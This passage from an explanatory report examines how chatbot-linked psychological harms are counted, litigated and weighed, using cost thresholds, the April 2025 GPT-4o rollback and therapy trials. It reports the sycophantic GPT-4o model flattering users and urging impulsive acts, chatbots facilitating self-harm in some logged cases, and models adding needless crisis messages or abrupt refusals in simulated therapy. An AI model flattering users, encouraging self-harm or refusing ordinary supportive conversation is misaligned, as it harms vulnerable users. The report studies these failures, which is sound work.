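Daniel doesn't appear in it, because he never mentioned suicide. He could sue under SB 243 if a violation caused him actual injury, but praising his motor is not obviously a violation. The company might also deny that its general chatbot is a companion chatbot. The law covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship, which describes many general chatbots, and the JCOTS study concluded that policy should not distinguish between general and companion chatbots.

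Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found companion chatbot laws already in effect in New York, California and Hawaii, with nine more due in 2027. All emphasize disclosure, crisis protocols and protection of minors, but they cover different products. California has since added SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, which requires operators to assess risks to children before releasing a new chatbot (Brinsa, 2026, *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable*). This assessment requires a judgment about possible harm rather than a count of cases.

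California also has a law, SB 53, on serious incidents at companies that develop the most advanced models. It covers catastrophic risks, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and deaths or bodily injuries after a company loses control of a model, so a psychotic illness would not qualify.

### The FTC's "substantial injury"

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, can act against companies for unfair practices. Under section 5(n) of the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

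In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC said that substantial injury involves money in most cases but can also include unwarranted risks to health and safety. "Emotional impact and other more subjective types of harm" will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, and the agency gave the example of an advertisement that offends some viewers' tastes. This is close to Feinberg's distinction between offence and harm. In a footnote, the FTC allowed for an exception in an extreme case where someone could clearly demonstrate tangible injury, and compared it to debt collectors harassing people with late-night calls.

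Courts have since gone a little further. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2007), which concerned a company that sold people's phone records, a federal judge accepted that the emotional harm of being stalked and harassed was substantial. Daniel's case doesn't depend on that ruling, since psychosis is damage to health and he lost money through his admission and missed wages. Walter's loss is harder to count because he has no medical condition or bill.

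Under the 1980 statement, a small harm to a large number of people can also be substantial. To apply this to the two million people who each skip a dinner with friends because of an app, the FTC would first have to treat a missed dinner as an injury. It would then have to weigh that injury against the comfort the app gives them, and explain why they couldn't have chosen to go to the dinner.

The FTC judges companies' practices and doesn't keep a register of victims. Likely injury is enough, so if the FTC can show that the chatbot's design creates a significant risk of episodes like Daniel's, it doesn't have to prove that the chatbot caused his. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The FTC can issue such orders without accusing anyone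 of breaking the law.

### The October 2026 suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of violating state consumer-protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust, for example by reinforcing delusions. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" but that no system can be perfect.

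The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims to the public about products that were harmful, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The examples include suicide, violence, dangerous medical advice, delusions, poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking, so the complaints allege both psychological and epistemic harm.

In a deception case, a state generally has to show that a claim was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to their choices, but it doesn't usually have to show that anyone was hurt. The consumer fraud statutes of Arizona and West Virginia apply whether or not a practice misled or damaged anyone, and Iowa's usually lets the state seek an injunction or reimbursement without proof of damages. Unfairness claims, by contrast, do require injury. Iowa, for example, defines an unfair practice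 much as the FTC does, as one that causes substantial, unavoidable injury that isn't outweighed by its benefits.

In the deception claims, injuries serve mainly as evidence that ChatGPT was not as safe as OpenAI claimed. A state could use Daniel's records even if a jury in his own lawsuit would find the cause uncertain. Evidence of what the company knew may be even more useful. If staff had warned that the model encouraged delusions while OpenAI marketed it as safe, the state could argue that the marketing was already misleading before Daniel opened the app.

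Florida had sued first, in June 2026. Its Attorney General alleges that ChatGPT has encouraged vulnerable people into suicide and that "users have lost critical thinking skills". No trial has yet established either claim. According to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*, the state's deceptive practices law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, meaning one where the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. If a court treated each of a million misled customers as a separate wilful violation, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion, even if none of them had suffered harm to their health.

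PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the Florida complaint also includes claims for negligence and strict liability. Those claims do require harm and causation. Florida asked for a temporary injunction in September, and Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the case as pending. The eight October suits appear to be at an early stage too.

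A state could therefore win a large penalty without anyone deciding whether ChatGPT can cause psychosis. A finding of deception would establish that OpenAI overstated its product's safety, so it would be wrong to record it in a register as proof of psychological harm.

### Where Daniel's case ends up

| Rule | Does it count Daniel? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| OECD definitions | Probably, as a serious incident | Whether the person recording it thinks the chatbot contributed |
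| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | His chatbot is not a high-risk system |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if the developer learns of him | Whether it reasonably suspects a link |
| EU ban on manipulation | Possibly, as evidence | Whether learned flattery is a manipulative technique |
| AI Incident Database | Only if someone publishes his story | An allegation is enough |
| CSET framework | Uncertain | Whether annotators see a direct link |
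| SB 243 report | No | He never received a crisis referral |
| FTC | As evidence | Whether the practice is likely to cause substantial injury |
| State deception laws | As evidence | Whether OpenAI's safety claims were misleading |

If Daniel had no earlier diagnosis, a direct link would be easier to accept and the developer would have stronger grounds for suspicion, but he still would not be counted in the SB 243 report, and his chatbot still would not be a high-risk system. Publicity would make a bigger difference. If his sister gave one interview, his case could enter the AI Incident Database within days, and the developer might then have to report it to the AI Office.

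Walter is unlikely to be counted by any regulator or register. He has no illness, hospital record or complaint, and even the OECD's broad list has no obvious place for losing touch with two friends. If a journalist interviewed him for a feature about loneliness, an editor at the AI Incident Database could accept his account as an alleged harm, but only if Walter was willing to call it a harm.

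## How should counting too much be weighed against missing real failures?

The rules that count Daniel's case and the rules that leave it out lead to different actions, and mistakes in some of those actions do more harm than in others. A developer that investigates a false alarm loses some staff time. A court that wrongly blames a company takes its money and damages its reputation. Decision theory offers a simple way to set thresholds that reflect these differences.

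### A threshold from two costs

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability p that a reported case is a real harm caused by a chatbot. Call the cost of a wrong count C_over and the cost of a missed harm C_miss. If she counts the case, she is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_over. If she leaves it out, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Counting is cheaper when

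p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_over

which rearranges to

p > C_over / (C_over + C_miss)

Whoever sets the threshold has to decide how many false counts are as bad as one missed failure. This doesn't require putting a price on a psychotic episode, because only the relative harm of the two errors matters.

In the earlier example of a hundred reports, each has a 40 percent chance of being a real harm. On average, counting them all produces 60 wrong counts, and counting none misses 40 real harms. In each row of the table, the less serious error has a weight of one.

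| Decision | Relative costs | Threshold | Cost of counting all | Cost of counting none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an investigation | A miss costs 9 times as much | 10% | 60 | 360 |
| Civil liability | Equal | 50% | 60 | 40 |
| Criminal conviction | A wrong count costs 19 times as much | 95% | 1,140 | 40 |

The reviewer should therefore investigate every report, but a court should not uphold any of the claims without better evidence. The ratios of nine and nineteen are only illustrations. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which would put the threshold for a conviction at 91 percent.

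The formula assigns no loss to correct decisions. An investigation takes staff time even when the suspicion is right, but including that time raises the first threshold only from 10 to 11 percent.

How much a miss matters also depends on how bad the harm is. If missing a death is 99 times as bad as a needless investigation, a 1 percent chance of a real failure is enough to investigate. If missing a week of poor sleep is only as bad as a needless investigation, the chance has to be above 50 percent. A developer can therefore reasonably investigate a suicide on much weaker evidence than it would need for a complaint about poor sleep.

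### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced a choice of this kind in April 2025, while preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It published a short account of what happened when it withdrew the update and a longer one on 2 May.

The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI wrote in its longer account that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

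OpenAI then put the combined model through its usual checks. The model generally scored well on standard sets of test questions. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers about subjects such as suicide. None of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, though staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

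The only warning came from some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before release. They said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable test results. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

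The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of OpenAI's accounts, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. It attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers.

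This was an alignment failure by OpenAI's own standard, because its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

### Which threshold would have caught it?

A threshold that required an injured user could not have stopped the launch, because nobody outside the A/B test had used the model yet. It would hardly have helped afterwards either, because the update was fully available for about three days, and courts and hospitals take far longer than that to establish what made someone ill.

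Lowering the threshold on the user ratings wouldn't have worked, because people liked the flattering model and rated it well. OpenAI needed either a direct test of sycophancy or a willingness to act on the testers' unease.

Suppose that unease meant a one in five chance of a serious problem. A company that delays a launch only when a problem is more likely than not would have gone ahead. But if releasing a bad update is nine times as bad as delaying a good one by two weeks, the company should wait whenever the chance of a serious problem is above 10 percent, so it should have waited here. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so needlessly delaying every one by two weeks would have added only ten weeks in total.

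The figure of one in five is invented, and this judgement benefits from hindsight. OpenAI's accounts don't include how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. Still, a two-week delay would probably have been enough to find the problem, since the company recognised it within two days of the full release. A tester could have given the model a series of bad business plans and counted how many it praised.

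OpenAI in effect used different thresholds for delaying the update and for withdrawing it. It wanted more than a hunch to delay the launch, but later withdrew the update without proof that anyone had fallen ill. The threshold for withdrawal was the right one, and the company has since moved its launch threshold closer to it. It promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good, relying on proxy measurements or testers' impressions if necessary.

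### Crisis messages and abrupt refusals

Delaying an update does users little harm, but the precautions developers build into chatbots can hurt some of the people they are meant to protect. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. The patient describes a traumatic memory in detail and stays with the distress until it becomes more bearable. A therapist who interrupts to say "you are safe" can undermine the treatment, because the patient needs to learn that they can survive the distress without outside comfort.

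In one scenario, a patient was reliving a car crash. A therapist following the protocol would only ask for a distress rating. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small model from Google, told the patient to feel the floor beneath their feet and to call a crisis line if they couldn't keep themselves safe. In another scenario, the patient recalled being taken hostage, and the same model gave instructions for surviving the siege.

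Three other language models judged the replies and flagged inappropriate crisis messages 274 times, though several judges may have flagged the same reply. Gemini's replies received 139 of the flags and Claude Sonnet 4.6's received two. This gap suggests that a developer can greatly reduce this error without giving up crisis messages altogether.

No patients took part, so the study measured how models behave, not whether anyone got worse. The judges agreed poorly on whether replies were therapeutically appropriate (κ = 0.27). Suhas and colleagues attribute the failures to safety training, but they compared finished products rather than the same model with and without that training.

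The evidence on refusals is thinner. In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) propose the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the distress a user may feel when a chatbot suddenly ends an emotional conversation for safety reasons. They describe a user who felt deeply understood until an automated warning interrupted the conversation and left them distressed and isolated. They recommend that chatbots explain their limits early and offer a choice of next steps instead of stopping. Their argument is conceptual and draws on a few reports, and they call for research to test it.

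In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who used chatbots in a mental health crisis, one participant became frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline" and went to sleep without calling. The researchers regarded sleep as less desirable than seeking help but still a sign that the immediate danger had eased, so the case is weak evidence that the messages did damage and better evidence that they didn't work. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) notes that only a minority of people call when a search about suicide brings up a crisis line, so a developer that counts a referral as a success will often be wrong.

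Missing a real failure can be much worse than counting too much. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found 69 messages in which participants expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 percent of cases, but in 9.9 percent, or about seven, they encouraged or facilitated it. One needless helpline number is a minor harm if it prevents a reply like that, but the harm grows if the numbers appear so often that people stop confiding in the chatbot.

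### Monitoring people who are not in danger

A developer can also respond to risk by watching its users more closely, and some people want it to alert the police or a relative. The decision rule is useful here because suicide is hard to predict. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a meta-analysis, calculated that between 0.06 and 0.10 percent of the people such algorithms flag in the general population would die by suicide within a year. Even at the higher figure, an algorithm flags 999 people wrongly for each one it flags correctly. Acting on a flag would make sense only if missing a suicide were at least 999 times as bad as acting on a false alarm. Showing someone a phone number may meet that test, but sending police to their home probably doesn't.

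Prediction works better in groups at higher risk. Among people who had recently left hospital after treatment for self-harm, between 11 and 17 percent of those flagged would die by suicide within a year, which means about five to eight false alarms for each correct one. Prediction is harder over shorter periods because fewer people die in a day than in a year. In a model of patients discharged from psychiatric care, *Suicide risk assessment* estimates about 77 false alarms per correct prediction over a year and at least 4,600 over a single day.

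A chatbot may receive more direct evidence than these algorithms use, such as a message in which the user says when and how they plan to die. But indications like that are common. Ni and Yang cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 percent of weekly users express suicidal planning or intent. With 700 million users, that is about a million people a week, and the great majority will not die that week.

Intrusive monitoring may also lead people to stop confiding. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* quotes an anonymous commenter who credited ChatGPT with saving their life, partly because they could say they were suicidal without anyone calling the police. A single comment can't show how many others feel the same. But the concern is plausible, because fear of being detained already keeps some people from calling crisis lines.

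Less intrusive monitoring may burden users very little. In May 2026, OpenAI described safety summaries that help ChatGPT recognise a risk of self-harm or violence that emerges only over time. In internal tests of everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. This suggests the summaries don't make ordinary answers worse, but the tests didn't measure whether users minded the company keeping them.

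### What the therapy trials found

The worst effect of counting too much might be that people lose help they now get. If a developer responds to a high count of harms by making its chatbot refuse to discuss depression, people who would have benefited from those conversations can't have them, and nobody records them as victims.

The best-known evidence that chatbots can help comes from a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College developed with psychologists and psychiatrists. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and their colleagues recruited 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use the app and 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks the app prompted people to use it, and it remained available for another four. On average, people used it for about six hours in total.

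According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent among users with depression and 31 percent among those with anxiety. In a third group, concerns about weight and body image fell by 19 percent. These figures compare people with their own earlier scores, and some would have improved without the chatbot. But users improved significantly more than people on the waiting list at both four and eight weeks.

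The trial doesn't show that Therabot would be safe without supervision. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and they corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Heinz himself said that no generative AI system was ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health. The trial also compared Therabot with a waiting list, which is easy to outperform because people on it know they are getting nothing.

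Ordinary chatbots are more relevant to the downside of over-inclusion because far more people use them. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy app, ordinary ChatGPT and no intervention over three weeks. Among the 147 participants analysed, depression scores on the main questionnaire fell more with either chatbot than with no intervention, by 0.47 standard deviations for the therapy app and 0.44 for ChatGPT. However, neither chatbot had a significant effect on a second measure of depression, on anxiety or on well-being. The researchers had not planned the comparison between ChatGPT and no intervention as a main test, so its result needs repeating. They also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, so the trial provides little evidence about people like Daniel, with his earlier diagnosis.

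Reviews of many trials also find more evidence of benefit for depression than for anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* pooled ten studies and found an average improvement in depression of 0.40 standard deviations, but its eight studies of anxiety showed almost no effect. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* reports a benefit for anxiety of 0.28 against groups that received nothing and 0.18 against groups that received some other activity. The difference was not statistically significant, but it fits the suspicion that comparing chatbots with waiting lists makes them look more effective.

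These benefits belong in the calculation, but they don't cancel out the harms. A chatbot can relieve mild depression in many people while making a few others psychotic, and a developer may be able to prevent the psychosis without losing the relief. For example, GPT-4o became less flattering when OpenAI restored the earlier version, and people could still talk to it about their troubles.

### When false alarms hide real ones

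The decision rule treats each case separately, but reviewers have limited time, so a stricter filter can help them find more real failures even if it discards some. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 reports a month, of which 50 describe real failures, and its staff can investigate 100. If they choose at random, they will find about five. If a stricter filter first cuts the reports to 200, discarding ten of the real ones and keeping 40, the staff will find about 20 by investigating 100 at random.

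This is a reason to rank reports or hire more reviewers before deleting any reports. The ten discarded cases might include a new kind of failure that the filter doesn't recognise. If a filter automatically blocks every reply it flags, the developer may never learn how many were harmless. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* warns that suppressing content outright can hide false-positive rates and drive users to less restrictive services.

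### Would more liability make suicide prevention worse?

Some critics think the law already pushes developers to be too cautious. In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, Miers and Yeh note that nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek professional help, often because of stigma or fear of losing a job. Chatbots are always available and don't judge. In a study of more than 1,000 Replika users, 30 said the app had helped them avoid suicide.

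Miers, a law professor, and Yeh, a law student, argue that a company will act defensively if it could be liable for any conversation later linked to a death. It can't reliably predict which conversations those will be, so its safest policy is to refer users to 988, the American crisis line, at the first sign of distress, or to end the conversation. Either response may shame users or stop them from talking. The company also has less reason to invest in better ways to detect suicidal thoughts, because each attempt creates new legal risk. Miers and Yeh therefore suggest that lawmakers consider shielding developers from liability, much as Section 230, an American law, protects websites from most claims over what their users post.

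Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* supports this with an example from the 1990s. A New York court had held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post partly because it moderated its forums. The ruling gave other services a reason not to moderate at all, which Section 230 removed. If trying to help a suicidal user exposes a company to more lawsuits than ignoring the user would, companies may likewise stop trying.

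Supporters of liability reply that companies need a reason to take care. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a psychiatry journal, accepts that Therabot helped people but argues that commercial chatbots have an incentive to keep users engaged, even when that isn't good for them. It proposes requiring companies to show that their products are safe before releasing them widely. Nonnecke, who works for an advocacy group, compares chatbots with children's toys and wants Congress to impose a duty of care. One Techdirt reader commented that a physical product that occasionally talked people into suicide would be taken off the market, however useful others found it.

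Lior (2026) argues in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* that a duty to protect or warn could make the law clearer for AI companies. The title refers to a Californian case from the 1970s in which a patient told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman and later did so. The court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the people their patients threaten. However, a similar duty for AI companies could require monitoring that may discourage people from confiding.

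Miers and Yeh are right that the two errors don't get equal attention in court. The family of someone who died after a bad reply can sue, but a person who would have lived if a chatbot had kept talking will never appear as a claimant, and their family may not know that anything went wrong. This gives companies a reason to be more cautious than is good for their users.

The rest of the argument is weaker. Linking a chatbot to a death is not enough for liability, in an ordinary lawsuit or under California's SB 243, because families must still prove causation and either fault or a defect. The comparison with Section 230 is also poor, because a chatbot's replies come from the company's own product. The Replika users' accounts are encouraging but have no comparison group.

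There is also some evidence against the prediction that companies will withdraw from these conversations, since at least one company that was sued chose to invest in better replies. In October 2025, two months after Adam Raine's parents sued the company, OpenAI announced that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 percent. OpenAI measured this itself, and the lawsuit may not have been the reason for the work. Part of the improvement could also be the extra referrals that Miers and Yeh fear.

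A broad shield would protect careless companies along with careful ones. A narrower one might protect a company that follows a clinically tested protocol and reports its failures, but not one that ignores its own staff's warnings. Researchers could test the underlying claim by comparing how chatbots respond to distress before and after new state laws take effect, and whether users keep talking after those responses.

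### Which costs has anyone measured?

| Cost | What researchers have measured | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded crisis messages | How often models insert them in simulated therapy | Whether they make patients worse |
| Abrupt refusals | Nothing beyond individual accounts | How many people they hurt, and how badly |
| Intrusive monitoring | How poorly algorithms predict suicide | How many users stop confiding |
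| Lost benefit | Short-term relief of depression in trials | How much of it stricter counting would remove |
| Signals lost in noise | No figures for chatbot reports | How many real failures reviewers overlook |
| More liability | Nothing direct | Whether it worsens suicide prevention |
| Missed failures | How often chatbots encouraged self-harm in a small set of logs | How many injuries followed |

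Nobody can currently calculate the ratio of C_over to C_miss from data. But most of the costs in the table come from what people do after a case has been counted. Adding a case to a register doesn't in itself end a conversation or send police to someone's home, so it's possible to record cases freely and act on them selectively.

### Suspected, probable and established

Under graded counting, reviewers record each case with a grade, as drug-safety reviewers do, and each grade triggers a different action. The decision rule sets the boundaries between grades. The table uses the three thresholds above, though a register could use others.

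| Grade | Probability that the chatbot caused the harm | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 10 to 50% | The developer preserves the log and investigates the model's replies |
| Probable | 50 to 95% | A regulator reviews the case, and the developer has to fix the fault or explain why it hasn't |
| Established | Above 95% | The case enters the public total of confirmed harms |

Ms A, who came to believe she was in contact with her dead brother, would probably be a suspected case, and the Danish student who slept well and took no drugs would be a probable one. Perhaps no published case of psychosis would reach the top grade. The 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed would be a good source of suspected cases, though most would need a chat log or medical records to reach a higher grade.

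A register with one threshold loses information that a graded register keeps. With a threshold of 50 percent, it would leave out all hundred reports in the earlier example. A graded register would list them as suspected cases, and its staff could estimate that about 40 were real harms without claiming to know which.

Suspected cases are also useful for spotting changes. If a developer normally receives 10 suspected cases a week and receives 60 in the weekend after an update, it should check whether a news story prompted the extra reports. If not, it has good reason to withdraw the update, even if no single case is ever reclassified as probable.

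The grades will be less exact than the percentages make them look. Two experienced reviewers may put the same case at 40 and 60 percent, on either side of a boundary. Such disagreements matter less if neighbouring grades lead to similar actions, so a suspected case should prompt some work and a probable case more. A severe case should also be able to trigger an investigation even if it falls below the suspected grade, because the consequences of missing it would be so serious.

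### Headlines, disputed costs and interested counters

Journalists and campaigners may drop the grades, much as an OECD incident monitor presented the suspected cases in the Danish psychiatric records as established harms. During the Covid-19 pandemic, opponents of vaccination quoted unverified death reports from an American database as if vaccines had caused all the deaths. An inflated total could scare people away from useful products and, if Haslam's worry about broad concepts of harm is justified, make some users feel more damaged.

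A register can make it harder for people to add its grades together by never publishing a combined total and by calling its lowest grade "reports under investigation" instead of "harms". Some people will add them anyway. But without a register, the public would have to rely only on lawsuits and news stories, which are no better at separating suspicion from proof.

People who weigh missed harms and needless investigations differently can still agree about many cases. Suppose a patients' group thinks a missed harm is 19 times as bad as a needless investigation, and a developer thinks it is only four times as bad. The group should want to investigate any case with at least a 5 percent chance of being real, and the developer any case with at least a 20 percent chance, so they disagree only about cases between 5 and 20 percent. They will probably disagree more about whether to withdraw a product.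 The developer loses the income while users bear most of the harm, so neither should set the threshold for withdrawal alone.

Developers' interest in the result is a more serious problem. They hold the logs, write the definitions and set the sensitivity of the detectors, and small errors in a classifier can greatly change the estimated rate of a rare problem. A company can keep its count low without lying by grading doubtful cases as below suspicion. Commercial and statistical reasons for optimism can also coincide, as they did with GPT-4o, when users' approval was both good for business and the evidence that the update was ready. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the testers' doubts, but outsiders learned of them only after the update had failed.

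Developers should still do the first sorting, because nobody else can read so many conversations quickly. Outside reviewers should grade the serious cases and check a random sample of those the company dismissed. If one in 50 of the sampled cases should have been classed as at least suspected, and the company dismissed 10,000 in total, then about 200 are missing from the register.

Companies may also avoid recording suspicions that a claimant's lawyer could later read to a jury. American courts already refuse to treat safety improvements made after an accident as proof of fault, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. Lawmakers could protect a "suspected" grade in the same way. Families could still use the chat log and the company's internal warnings as evidence, but not the fact that the company had thought the case worth investigating.
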